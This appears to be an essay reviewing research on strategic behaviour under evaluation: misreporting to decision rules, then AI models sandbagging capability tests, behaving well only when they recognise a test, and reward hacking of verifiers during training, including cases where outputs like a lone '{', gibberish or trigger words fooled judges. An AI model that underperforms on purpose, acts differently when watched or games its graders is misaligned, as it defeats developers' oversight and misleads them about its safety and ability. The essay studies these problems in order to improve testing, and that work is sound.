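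The judge often has to learn from past records what to look for. Suppose a bank's honest records show that a product suits only people with savings between $1,000 and $10,000. Thirty percent of its customers have less, 25% are in that range and 45% have more. The rule that accepts only balances in that range fits the records perfectly. Once the bank announces this rule, the richest 45% underreport their savings and get the product too, so 45% of verdicts are wrong.

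An incentive-compatible rule can never treat a higher balance worse than a lower one, so the bank can only set a minimum balance, accept everyone or accept no one. Its best choice is to accept no one, which gets 25% of verdicts wrong because it rejects every customer the product suits.

No other rule would do better than the incentive-compatible one, so incentive compatibility is not the reason the bank loses these customers. Whatever rule the bank announces, a rich customer can get the best verdict available at any lower balance, so the bank may as well give her that verdict for an honest statement. Economists call this argument the revelation principle. It requires misreporting to be transitive, meaning that if A can pass as B and B can pass as C, then A can pass as C. Incentive compatibility also makes learning easier here, because the bank estimates only one number, the minimum balance,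 and is less likely to fit its rule to accidents in the records.

When misreporting is not transitive, requiring honesty can make a decision rule less accurate. In another of Zhang and Conitzer's examples, half the applicants are unqualified beginners and half are qualified intermediates. Beginners can pass as intermediates and intermediates can pass as experts, but beginners cannot pass as experts, and there are no real experts. A rule that accepts intermediates makes no mistakes on honest data, but half its decisions are wrong once beginners pose as intermediates. Every incentive-compatible rule is also wrong half the time, because it must treat beginners at least as well as intermediates. Accepting only apparent experts gets every decision right, but every qualified applicant then has to pose as an expert. The school's strict cutoff of 0.7 had the same drawback.

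### Test scores that applicants leave out

US colleges accept scores from two admission tests, the SAT and the ACT. Some applicants take both and submit only the better one, and a college can't tell them from applicants who took only one. Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data*, give an example with eight equally common kinds of applicant:

| True scores | Share who deserve a place |
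|---|---|
| SAT high, ACT high | 90% |
| SAT high, ACT low | 70% |
| SAT low, ACT high | 30% |
| SAT low, ACT low | 10% |
| Only SAT, high | 60% |
| Only ACT, high | 60% |
| Only SAT, low | 20% |
| Only ACT, low | 20% |

If everyone reported honestly, the college would admit the four kinds of applicant who deserve a place more often than not, and 25% of its decisions would be wrong. But applicants with a low SAT and a high ACT would then gain by hiding the SAT, which would raise the error rate to 30%. The best truthful rule has an error rate of 27.5% and rejects everyone who submits only a high ACT score. It still admits applicants who submit only a high SAT score, because even those who hide a low ACT deserve a place 70% of the time.

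Truthfulness makes the college more accurate than ignoring withholding would, but the college then rejects every honest applicant who took only the ACT and scored high, even though 60% of them deserve a place. This problem arises only because some honest applicants lack a score. If everyone had taken both tests, the college could reject anyone who left one out.

Krishnaswamy and colleagues prove that every truthful rule in this setting amounts to letting applicants choose among several rules, each of which uses a particular set of scores and rejects anyone missing one of them. For data with many features, they offer a simpler method. It scales every feature to be positive and never gives one a negative weight, so reporting an additional feature can't hurt an applicant.

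### Tests that applicants pass one at a time

Using several tests doesn't guarantee that an applicant meets all the criteria. *Sequential Strategic Screening* (2023) studies firms that apply tests in stages. Once an applicant passes a test, she no longer has to meet its criterion, because the next decision depends only on the next test. She can pass every test even if she started far from meeting all the criteria at once.

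Suppose a firm wants traders with an ability of at least 10 but can't observe ability directly, so it uses two interviews. The first adds ten points to an applicant's ability for each degree of boldness she shows, the second adds ten for each degree of caution, and the pass mark in both is 10. An applicant who behaved the same way in both would need an ability of at least 10 to pass. But an applicant with no ability can pass by seeming one degree bold in the first interview and one degree cautious in the second. If she starts out neutral, she changes her manner by three degrees in total, and at no point does she meet both criteria at once.

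The firm can close this gap by applying both criteria to the same performance. This also applies to AI companies, which test a model for usefulness and safety before release. If a model passes the usefulness tests by being bold and the safety tests by being cautious, the results don't show that it can be useful and safe at the same time.

### A capable model can feign weakness

Several AI companies make a model's release depend on how capable it proves to be. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, quote policies from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI under which more dangerous capabilities require stronger safeguards. If a high score leads to tighter restrictions, a model whose objective favors freedom to act has an incentive to score low deliberately, which is called sandbagging.

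Bergemann and colleagues treat sandbagging as a case of partial verification. A model can hide an ability by deliberately failing a problem it could solve, but it can't demonstrate an ability it lacks. The developer commits to a policy that maps test results to permissions, and the model decides how well to perform.

In the model, the right action depends on the situation and lies anywhere between 0 and 1. It could be how many millions of dollars an AI purchasing agent should spend. The agent knows the right amount but prefers to spend *b* more, where *b* is its bias. The developer can't see the right amount and can only set a spending limit. Capability also limits the agent, because a weak agent can't carry out the largest actions.

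For a fully capable agent, the best limit is 1 − *b*. Raising the limit helps when the right amount is above it, because the agent was spending too little. It hurts when the right amount is slightly below the limit, because the agent overspends by more. At 1 − *b* the two effects balance. A less capable model with the same bias has the same best limit, unless it can't spend that much anyway. The limits a developer would choose if it knew everything about two models might look like this:

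| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Most it can spend | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| **If the stronger model is better aligned** | | |
| Bias | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Ideal limit | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| **If the stronger model is worse aligned** | | |
| Bias | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Ideal limit | 0.8 | 0.6 |

If the stronger model is better aligned, the developer can announce the ideal limits. The weaker model would benefit from the limit of 0.9, but it can't pass the hard test. The stronger model can fail the test on purpose, but that would lower its limit to 0.6. The developer therefore does as well as if it had known both models' capability and bias from the start.

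If the stronger model is worse aligned, the same approach fails, because the stronger model can feign weakness and get a limit of 0.8 instead of 0.6. Limits can only stay the same or rise with demonstrated capability, but the developer wants them to fall. The closest it can get is a single limit for both models, which is best set at about 0.71 if the two are equally likely. Test results then don't affect permissions, so the developer gains nothing by asking for them.

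The average squared error in this example is 0.042 if the developer knows which model it has, 0.047 if it uses the common limit, and 0.049 if it offers the ideal limits and the stronger model sandbags. The policy that is most accurate when test results are honest therefore produces the largest of the three errors when the stronger model sandbags. Like the tax office's reversed rule, it rewards low scores, though the developer didn't intend it to.

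Bergemann and colleagues also consider a bias that first rises with capability and then falls. In that case, the developer sets the same limit for models of intermediate capability and relaxes it for the most capable ones, whose scores prove that they belong to the well-aligned group. Even when bias rises with capability, the developer may need no limits if the most capable model is still too weak to overspend by much.

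These results assume that the developer knows how bias is related to capability, which nobody knows in practice. They also assume that the developer can learn about bias only through capability. A direct measurement of alignment, or a method that reliably reveals hidden ability, would give the developer evidence that the model can't withhold. The companies' policies also respond to high scores partly by adding safeguards against human misuse, which don't necessarily limit the model's own freedom to act.

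### Whether models have stable preferences

A model has a reason to feign weakness only if being released would further its preferences. Bergemann and colleagues interpret these preferences in two ways. The model might literally have them, shaped by its training rewards in ways nobody fully understands. Or "preferences" might be only a convenient description of behaviour consistent enough to look like the pursuit of a goal. They expect commercial pressure to make future systems behave more consistently.

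A model could also come to behave strategically without reasoning about tests. If developers retrain or discard models whose misbehaviour they detect, the misbehaviour that remains will tend to be the kind that tests miss.

*Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), by the law firm CMS, summarizes a December 2025 report by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Some models could sandbag, or strategically underperform, when prompted to, but the institute had no evidence that they tried to do so unprompted. Research that Bergemann and colleagues cite also found that models underperformed after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions.

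More recent evidence from OpenAI raises doubts about treating a model's bias as a fixed number. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how AI agents dealt with warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six models did worse in the tests, whereas a model hiding bad intentions until its release should have done better in them. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true purpose or a false one shifted its performance substantially in opposite directions. The agents' behaviour seems to have depended on what they thought the task was, so a limit based on a bias measured in one setting could be wrong in another.

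In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) measured how often two Anthropic models cheated in an environment that tempted them to. After a line was added saying that the environment measured behaviour, the cheating rate fell from 57% to 53% for Claude Fable 5.1 and from 34% to 7% for the newer Fable 5.2. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers a single environment. We would expect a drop as large as Fable 5.2's from a model with a stable preference for looking honest, but also from one that reads the line as a reminder not to cheat.

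### Tests that a model can recognize

Besides sandbagging to hide what it can do, a model might hide what it would do by behaving well in tests and badly afterwards. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) use game theory to examine how much a clean test record proves when a model might do this. They stress that their argument does not require the model to be conscious or have real desires, only to behave as if it were strategic.

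In their example, a company runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests and releases it for 10,000 uses if it never inserts a security flaw. The company thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned and would like to insert flaws. If a misaligned assistant inserted them at random in 1% of tasks, passing every test would cut the chance that it is misaligned to less than 1 in 20,000. But if it could always tell tests from real use, it would pass every test and insert flaws after release, so the test results would leave the company's estimate at 50%.

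Now suppose a misaligned assistant can't tell tests from real use, and gains only from flaws it inserts in real use. It has to misbehave at the same rate in both, and its best rate is about 1 task in 1,000. At that rate, it has a 37% chance of passing all the tests. If it passes, it inserts about 10 flaws in 10,000 uses. An assistant that passes still has a 27% chance of being misaligned.

With 10,000 tests instead, this assistant would misbehave more rarely, so its chance of passing would still be 37%. But the expected number of flaws would fall from 10 to 1.

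The result depends on how the assistant values behaving well after release. If it valued a well-behaved use at more than about a thousandth of a flaw, its best choice with 1,000 tests would be never to misbehave. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, consider the opposite case, a misaligned model that would rather not be released than behave well. Such a model won't behave well often enough to survive many tests. If it dislikes behaving well as much as it likes misbehaving, it has about 1 chance in 2,700 of passing 10 tests. Testing can therefore catch a misaligned model, restrain it or do some of both, depending on preferences the company can't see.

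All of this requires that tests look like real use to the model and that the model can't remember earlier tests. A company can meet the second condition by running separate copies. Chen and colleagues prove that if a model gets only noisy clues about whether it is in a test, a large number of tests can still screen out misaligned models almost perfectly. Kovařík and colleagues show that conclusive clues are more dangerous. If real use sometimes includes events that could not occur in a test, a model may do best to behave well unless it sees one, and no number of tests will expose a model that does this. A test also can't reveal harm that the evaluator fails to notice.

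Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a test in which a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models' awareness of tests rose within months from near zero to close to the level of US models.

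The 96% is evidence that Mythos 5.2 can recognize a test only if the model suspects one less often in real conversations. If it had the same suspicion in 96% of those, the suspicion wouldn't help it tell the two apart. A model that suspects a test everywhere might also behave well everywhere, but its developer couldn't count on that, since the suspicion might fade in settings unlike any test.

Even a fully strategic model can't fake ability, so a good result still proves that the model can do at least that much, as Kovařík and colleagues note. A poor result on a test of dangerous skills is weaker evidence, because the model may have been able to do better.

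### When the developers are the ones being judged

Developers respond to tests too, by choosing what to train their models to do. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) gives the example of multiple-choice medical questions. A model that always guesses scores higher than one that answers "I don't know" when it is unsure, but it is less useful to a doctor. With four options, a random guess is right a quarter of the time, while an honest "I don't know" never counts as correct. A developer that trains for accuracy on this test therefore trains its model to guess when it is unsure.

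In *Strategic Evaluation*, a paper for the 2026 NeurIPS conference, Truong, Wang and colleagues study a different problem, in which an evaluator's tests measure real skills but leave some out. Suppose coding and medical advice matter equally to society, and a developer's budget allows any two skill levels whose squares add up to at most 1. The best split for society is about 0.71 in each, for an average of 0.71. If a public benchmark tests only coding, the developer scores highest with 1 in coding and 0 in medicine, for an average of 0.5. The developer hasn't cheated, because the model really is good at coding, but the even split would have been better for society.

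Truong and colleagues prove that whenever a fixed, published set of tasks leaves some tasks out, the missing tasks could be ones that make the developer's best model worse for society than another model it could have built. This is a worst-case result, and the benchmark may still work well if training for the published tasks also improves the skills needed for the missing ones.

One proposal is to draw tasks at random and keep them private beforehand. A developer that considers coding and medicine equally likely to come up will choose a skill level of 0.71 in each. A private benchmark can therefore encourage skills it never tests, as long as the developer thinks it might test them. Secrecy helps less if the developer misjudges the odds. A developer that thinks there is an 80% chance of a coding task will choose 0.97 in coding and 0.24 in medicine, for an average of 0.61 rather than 0.71.

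Truong and colleagues show that society's loss from such a mistake is at most four times the largest possible difference in any score, multiplied by the distance between the developer's beliefs and the tasks' true importance. That distance is 0.3 in the example, so the bound is 1.2, while the actual loss is 0.10. Since the loss can never exceed the largest possible difference in a score, the bound is uninformative once the distance reaches a quarter. But it guarantees that a developer with nearly correct beliefs will build a nearly ideal model.

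The benefit depends on the developer not knowing what the evaluator leaves out, and each round of testing reveals more about that. If the evaluator uses *k* new tasks in each of *t* rounds, out of *N* tasks that matter to society, Truong and colleagues' bound on the loss grows in proportion to

*kt* / (*kt* + *N*).

With 400 tasks and 8 used per round, the guarantee becomes empty in the 17th round. An upper bound can't show that losses grow, but in their simulations the losses did grow, and faster when the evaluator used more tasks per round. The simulated losses were small, at most a few thousandths of a unit.

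Using fewer tasks slows the leak but makes scores noisier, so a leaderboard might rank models partly by luck. A better remedy is to keep looking for neglected skills, for example through users' reports of failures, and add tasks that cover them. When the evaluator did this in the simulations, the loss rose at first and later fell. Truong and colleagues found the worst outcomes when the evaluator revealed many tasks and rarely updated them, which they say is the default for many benchmarks.

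Adding new tasks is slow. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a well-known benchmark collection, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years. Keeping tasks private doesn't always help. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market of developers, users and evaluators. They found that private tasks brought scores closer to users' satisfaction on most benchmarks but moved them further from it on a few.

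Secret tests are also harder for outsiders to check. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) recommends openness about procedures instead of individual test items, so that outsiders can hold an evaluator accountable without seeing questions still in use. This protects against developers training on the questions, but it may not prevent the problem that Truong and colleagues describe, because developers could use a detailed account of how an evaluator chooses its tasks to work out which skills it leaves out.

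## AI judges whose verdicts train other models

In an example from the last section, a developer chose to neglect medicine because a benchmark tested only coding. When a judge's verdicts train a model directly, nobody has to make such a choice. The model produces answers, the judge passes or fails each one, and a training algorithm makes the kinds of answer that passed more likely. The judge, which researchers call a verifier, may be a program that compares answers with a key, a set of tests that runs the model's code, or another language model. When answers are objectively right or wrong, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

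### Why training follows the incentive gap

Suppose a model complies with probability *p*, where complying means, for example, that it solves a programming problem instead of writing code that only looks right. A pass earns a reward of 1 and a fail earns 0, so the expected reward is

*p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR = FPR + *p* × (TPR − FPR).

Training changes *p* indirectly, by adjusting numbers inside the model that can take any value. The simplest such number is the log-odds of complying, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A small increase in the log-odds raises *p* by *p*(1 − *p*) times as much, so the expected reward rises at the rate

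*p*(1 − *p*) × (TPR − FPR).

Training moves the model up this slope. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) depends only on the model. It is largest when the model complies half the time, and close to zero when it almost always or almost never complies. The judge affects only the other factor, the incentive gap. The model learns to comply if the gap is positive, learns not to comply if it is negative, and learns nothing if it is zero.

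Accuracy can therefore mislead a developer, as it misled the tax office. If 98% of a model's answers comply, a judge that passes every answer is 98% accurate, but the model can't learn anything from its verdicts because they are all the same.

In the tax model, people whose costs are too high never comply. The simplest kind of training has no such costs, so even a tiny positive gap eventually pushes *p* towards 1. Many developers add something that works like a cost, a penalty for moving away from the original model. If the penalty is β times the usual measure of that distance (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and the original model complied with probability *p*₀, the best trade-off is where

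ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = ln(*p*₀/(1 − *p*₀)) + (TPR − FPR)/β.

This is Penn and Patty's formula for the compliance rate, with the original rate *p*₀ in place of the share who would comply unprompted and 1/β in place of the net reward. With a *p*₀ of 16%, as in the tax office example, and a β of 0.1, a gap of 38 points would raise compliance to about 90%. A gap of 15 points would raise it to 46%, and the reversed rule's gap of minus 5.5 points would lower it to 10%.

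Without the penalty, the reversal is starker. Judge A passes 99.9% of compliant answers and 99.8% of the rest. Judge B passes no compliant answers and 0.1% of the rest. After enough training, a model under Judge A always complies and a model under Judge B never does, so both judges are 99.9% accurate. A developer who compared the judges' accuracy on the trained models' answers would have no reason to prefer Judge A, which trained its model to comply. The bank made the same mistake when it steered its borrowers and then graded its own forecasts.

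### Training on verdicts that are wrong at random

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derive the same result for GRPO, a widely used training algorithm that compares several answers to each prompt. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes the speed of learning but not its direction. They then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, on about 10,000 Python problems and flipped some of the verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of a separate set of test problems. The accuracy column below, calculated from that figure, shows how often each judge would have been right about the untrained model.

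| TPR | FPR | Incentive gap | Accuracy at the start | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 100 points | 100% | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 70 points | 81% | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 30 points | 91% | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 30 points | 39% | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −10 points | 41% | 0.2% |

The results rank by the gap, not by accuracy. Training with the 81% accurate judge improved the model more than training with the 91% accurate one. Of the two judges with accuracy near 40%, one improved the model and the other destroyed almost all of the model's ability to solve the problems.

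The two judges with a gap of 30 points did not train models equally well, possibly because GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation. When a judge passes few answers, its rewards vary little, so GRPO magnifies them more. At the start of training, this makes learning about 2.3 times as fast under the judge that wrongly fails answers as under the one that wrongly passes them. By the same calculation, the advantage would reverse once the model solved more than half of its problems.

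A positive gap does not guarantee that training will succeed. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors. In one of them, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on a mathematics benchmark when the rewards for 40% of the training questions were reversed, compared with 76% when none were. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, although the gap was still 40 points and the simple theory predicts only slower learning in that case.

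The theory also assumes that the judge's mistakes depend only on whether an answer complies. A real judge's mistakes often depend on the answer's appearance, which a model can learn to change.

### A rare cheat that beats compliance

Imagine that a judge grades 1,000 answers from a model:

| Kind of answer | Number | Share that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 500 | 90% |
| Honest failure | 495 | 2% |
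| Cheat | 5 | 95% |

The judge gets 93.5% of its verdicts right. Its TPR is 90% and its FPR, averaged over all noncompliant answers, is about 3%, so its incentive gap is 87 points. But a cheat is more likely to pass than a compliant answer. The average FPR doesn't show this because only one noncompliant answer in a hundred is a cheat.

With more than two kinds of behaviour, training compares each one's pass rate with the average. A useful textbook case is training that maximizes the expected reward but pays a price for moving away from the previous round's model. Rad and colleagues give the formula: each round multiplies the share of every behaviour by *e* raised to a multiple of its reward, then rescales the shares to add up to one. If that multiple is 1, compliance gains on honest failure by a factor of 2.4 per round, while cheating gains on compliance by only 5%. The judge's pass rates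 stay the same throughout:

| Round | Compliant | Cheats | Honest failures | Answers that pass | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.5% | 49.5% | 46% | 93.5% |
| 8 | 98.4% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 90% | 89% |
| 92 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 92% | 48% |
| 150 | 5% | 95% | 0% | 95% | 9% |

For the first eight rounds, training with the judge appears to work very well. Compliance then falls while the pass rate keeps rising, so a developer who watched only the reward would think the model was still steadily improving.

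How soon cheating overtakes compliance depends on the training method. A plain gradient step reinforces common behaviours more often than rare ones, so cheating would take far longer to overtake, and the developer might stop training first. This delay protects the developer only while cheating is rare.

Hard problems increase the advantage of cheating. Training can make a model attempt problems honestly more often, but it can't always make the attempts succeed. In the example, about half of honest attempts don't solve the problem, so honest attempts pass only 46% of the time, compared with 95% for cheats. If the model can't learn to solve more problems, cheating has an advantage of 49 points instead of 5, and even a judge that caught half of all cheats would still pass cheating slightly more often than honest work. This fits a study, covered in Gupta and Joshi's review, of models that could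 tamper with their own evaluator. In that study, cheating became established most easily when honest work earned little reward.

A small change in the judge can remove the 5-point advantage with little effect on its accuracy. If the judge passed 80% of cheats instead of 95%, it would make less than one additional correct verdict per 1,000. A judge that passed 80% of compliant answers and 10% of cheats would be only 89% accurate, but it would reward compliance much more than cheating.

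### How models differ from taxpayers

A taxpayer responds to a rule because she knows about it and wants to avoid an audit, but training can change a model that doesn't know the rule or want anything. If a meaningless phrase happens to fool the judge and the model happens to write it, training will make the phrase more common. Keeping the rule secret therefore protects less against models than against people. The objection that few people understand a rule well enough to exploit it is also much weaker for models.

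However, training can reinforce only what a model has already tried, whereas a taxpayer can think of a trick and use it at once. Rad and colleagues show that a behaviour with zero probability stays at zero. Each of their training runs drew roughly 160,000 answers, so a trick that the model used once in 10 million answers would have had less than a 2% chance of appearing in a run. This protection is weaker for a model that reasons about how its judge works or suspects it is being tested, since it may try things that would almost never occur by chance.

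Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, show that the effect of a checker's errors depends heavily on what a model already tries. They trained models to add decimal numbers, using a checker that had the right answers but also passed any answer containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open its answers with it and still did most of the arithmetic. When the word was "python", the model learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented result. According to Gupta and Joshi, the "python" model was right 0.6% of the time, compared with 64% for the "Certainly" model and 86% for a model trained with an accurate checker.

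A checker of this kind can look almost perfect before training. It passes every correct answer, and if the word is rare, it wrongly passes very few others. Its incentive gap starts close to 100 points but shrinks towards zero as the model learns to use the word in every answer. Egashira and colleagues found that the outcome depended mainly on how common the rewarded phrase was at first, and whether answers containing it were better or worse than average. When those answers were worse, common phrases led to collapse, while rare ones tended to disappear because the correct verdicts trained the model to avoid them.

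They also compared a checker that accepted answers slightly above or below the right number with one that accepted near misses on only one side. The second checker made fewer mistakes at the start but produced worse models, apparently because it trained them to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

Wrongly failing correct answers did much less damage. One checker failed every correct answer written in English, which at first was nearly all of them. One model got around this by learning to answer in Chinese, and its arithmetic then improved.

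### Judges that look better before training

Developers normally measure a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers before using it in training. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested whether a judge that does better on such a set also trains better models. They began with a program that checks mathematical answers by fixed rules. The answers it passed were almost always correct, but it failed some correct answers written in an unexpected form, so they added a small language model to recheck the answers it failed.

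They used this language model both as it came and after extra training that made it a better judge. Of the correct answers that the program had failed, the original caught 49% and the retrained version 62%. The retrained version was also right more often when it passed an answer. The results after training a model, Qwen2.5-7B, were the reverse:

| Judge | Average score of the best trained model |
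|---|---|
| Rules only | 55.0 |
| Rules and original language model | 57.3 |
| Rules and retrained language model | 55.6 |

About 450 steps into training with the retrained judge, the reward rose sharply while the quality of the answers, as measured by the stronger model GPT-4o, fell. The model being trained had learned to output a single symbol such as "{" or a long string of gibberish, which the judge passed.

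The original judge was nearly as easy to fool. In a separate test, meaningless symbols fooled it 24% of the time and the retrained judge 30% of the time, but no model exploited the original judge during training. Huang and colleagues suggest that their models weren't strong enough to find the trick, so a stronger model might exploit the original judge. Such symbols fooled another judge, which gave its verdict without writing out any reasoning, only 0.2% of the time. That judge was also more accurate than the retrained one on the fixed set, and its rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's throughout training. A judge can therefore be both accurate and hard to fool, but a developer has to test for both.

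Evidence also suggests that some false passes do little harm. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small coding models on 250 programming tasks. One group of runs used the original tests, about three per task, which let some wrong programs through. The other used about a hundred different tests per task. Zhang specified the main comparison before collecting the data. For the main model, the weaker tests inflated the reward during training by 8.37 percentage points. On new tasks, the models trained with those tests did only 0.20 points worse, a difference that could easily be chance.

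About 48% of the false passes, weighted by how often each occurred, went to programs with real bugs, and the rest went to programs that failed the extra tests for other reasons. The share of rewards that went to false passes didn't grow during training, and the untrained models already made the same kinds of error. In the largest group of errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, so there was no single trick for training to spread. Zhang limits the conclusion to models of this size and runs of this length. Still, the result shows that to predict harm, a developer needs to know both how many false passes there are and whether they have something in common that the model can learn to produce.

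### Accurate teachers that teach slowly

A judge can also train a model badly even if it never rewards bad answers. Many judges give graded scores instead of a pass or fail, and developers often measure their accuracy by how often they score the better of two answers higher. This measure ignores the size of the gap between the scores, which training depends on.

A judge that scores good answers 1.00, mediocre answers 0.99 and gibberish 0 puts every pair in the right order. But if the model being trained already avoids gibberish, turning a mediocre answer into a good one raises its reward by only 0.01. Suppose another judge gives a score of 1 to good answers 80% of the time and to mediocre answers 20% of the time, and otherwise gives 0. This judge makes many mistakes, but the same improvement raises the average reward by 0.60.

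Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a general version of this. They measure the variance of a judge's scores across the answers a model is likely to give. For a model with two behaviours that each earn a fixed score, this variance is *p*(1 − *p*) times the square of the gap between the scores, where *p* is the probability of one of the behaviours. They show that when the variance is low, training is slow however accurate the judge is. Training with a perfectly accurate judge can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly, if the second judge gives one excellent answer a much higher score than all the others.

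In their experiments, another AI model's scores served as the ground truth. They built a judge that ranked answers exactly as that model did but gave them scores that were closer together. After putting all the scores on the same scale, they compared this perfect judge with judges that correctly ranked between 59% and 66% of pairs of the trained model's own answers. The perfect judge improved the model much more slowly than the others. After one pass through the training prompts, improvement in the ground-truth score had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance of a judge's scores and −0.28 with its accuracy on the model's own answers. The negative correlation partly reflects the decision to include a perfect judge with compressed scores, so it isn't evidence that accuracy does harm in general.

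For the first couple of passes, one of the less accurate judges worked better than the true scores. With longer training, its mistakes began to matter, and the true quality of the model's answers levelled off sooner and could fall. Razin and colleagues found that a combination of accuracy and variance best predicted early improvement. They also found that different judges were best for different models, so ranking judges by accuracy alone can't identify the best one for every model.

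Searching for agreement with human graders can remove the incentive completely. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), an engineer's account from practice, describes a program that repeatedly rewrote a judge's instructions to bring its ratings of software closer to reference ratings, some from human experts and most from a model tuned to match them. One rewrite deleted the grading criteria. The judge stopped giving usable ratings, so the surrounding software recorded a 3 out of 5 for everything. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, because a constant 3 was closer to the reference ratings than the original judge's scattered 4s and 5s. The program selected the new instructions as an improvement, even though giving everything a 3 left no incentive gap.

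Models that grade themselves can have a worse problem. In one method, a model answers a question many times and treats its most common answer as correct. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which only 37% of these common answers were right at the start of training, but 92% of the verdicts on individual answers were. Suppose a model gives 64 answers to a question. Five give the same wrong number, two are right, and the other 57 are each wrong in a different way. The method rewards the five and rejects the rest, so 57 of its 64 verdicts are correct. But it rewards none of the right answers and 8% of the wrong ones, so its gap on that question is minus 8 points.

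On questions where the most common answer is right, the same method has a positive gap. It can therefore help overall, and it raised one model's score on a set of competition problems from 13% to 40%. In another study, every method of this kind eventually collapsed when trained on much larger sets of questions. In one run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising.

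### When "I don't know" earns nothing

A judge can grade every answer correctly and still discourage honesty. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this is one reason AI models state falsehoods confidently. They asked one model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so guessing raises a model's expected score, as it did on the last section's medical questions. For a model that is 30% sure of its answer, the incentive gap for admitting doubt is minus 30 percentage points, even if the judge marks every answer correctly. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but perhaps less than for a fair answer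 containing a false statement.

Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs *k* points and the model is right with probability *p*, it can expect

*p* − *k* × (1 − *p*)

from answering. This is more than zero only if *p* is above *k*/(*k* + 1). A tester who wants the model to answer only when it is more than *t* sure should therefore set *k* to *t*/(1 − *t*). For a threshold of 50% the penalty is 1 point, and for 90% it is 9. (For 75%, the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses a penalty of 4 to evaluate systems that look up documents before answering, so answering makes sense only when a system is at least 80% sure.

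Kalai and colleagues want tests to state the threshold in their instructions. A model can then adapt to each test, whereas an unstated penalty favours whichever model is about as cautious as the tester wants. They also want to change the main benchmarks instead of adding special tests for false statements, because adding tests would still leave developers with a reason to train models to guess on the existing benchmarks.

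The penalty works as intended only if the judge can recognize wrong answers. With a penalty of 3, a model should answer when its chance of passing is above 75%. If the judge passes 20% of wrong answers, an answer reaches that threshold when it is only 69% likely to be right. If wrong answers are persuasive enough to pass 60% of the time, the figure falls to 38%. A lenient judge can undo much of the penalty's effect, especially if training makes wrong answers more persuasive.

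Another approach, which *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) uses, is to ask the model for its confidence and subtract the squared error of that confidence from the usual reward. As with forecasts that can't affect the outcome, the model then earns the most on average by stating its true confidence. If it does so and is right with probability *p*, its expected total is *p*². A model that is 30% sure can expect 0.09 points if it says so, but loses 0.4 on average if it claims to be certain. Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model still gains by giving the answer most likely to be right. The user sees a doubtful answer with a warning instead of no answer. This is more useful to someone who can check the answer, but riskier for someone who ignores the warning.

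### What remedies do to the gap

The most direct remedy is a judge that passes fewer bad answers without failing more good ones. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, refined a judge's written instructions using records of AI agents' work, labelled with whether each task had really succeeded. On a set of customer-service tasks, the share of failures that the judge passed fell from 17.3% to 11.5%, with no change to its verdicts on successes. The incentive gap therefore grew by about 6 points. False passes fell by one third, not by roughly half as the paper describes, and the difference is only three cases. The researchers used the judge only to evaluate agents, so the experiment doesn't show whether the improvement would last if the judge's verdicts were used for training.

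A developer can also avoid telling the judge what its verdicts are for. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three AI judges rate the same answers as safe or unsafe, with and without a sentence saying that low scores would lead to retraining. The sentence made the judges more lenient, mostly towards subtly harmful answers but also towards good ones. On one safety benchmark, the gap between the shares of good and subtly harmful answers they passed shrank by 3 to 4 percentage points. A sentence saying that high scores would lead to wide release also made all three more lenient towards the subtly harmful answers. Only one judge produced written reasoning, and it did not mention these consequences, so reading it would not have revealed the problem. Leaving the sentence out takes no extra work, although a capable judge might guess the purpose anyway.

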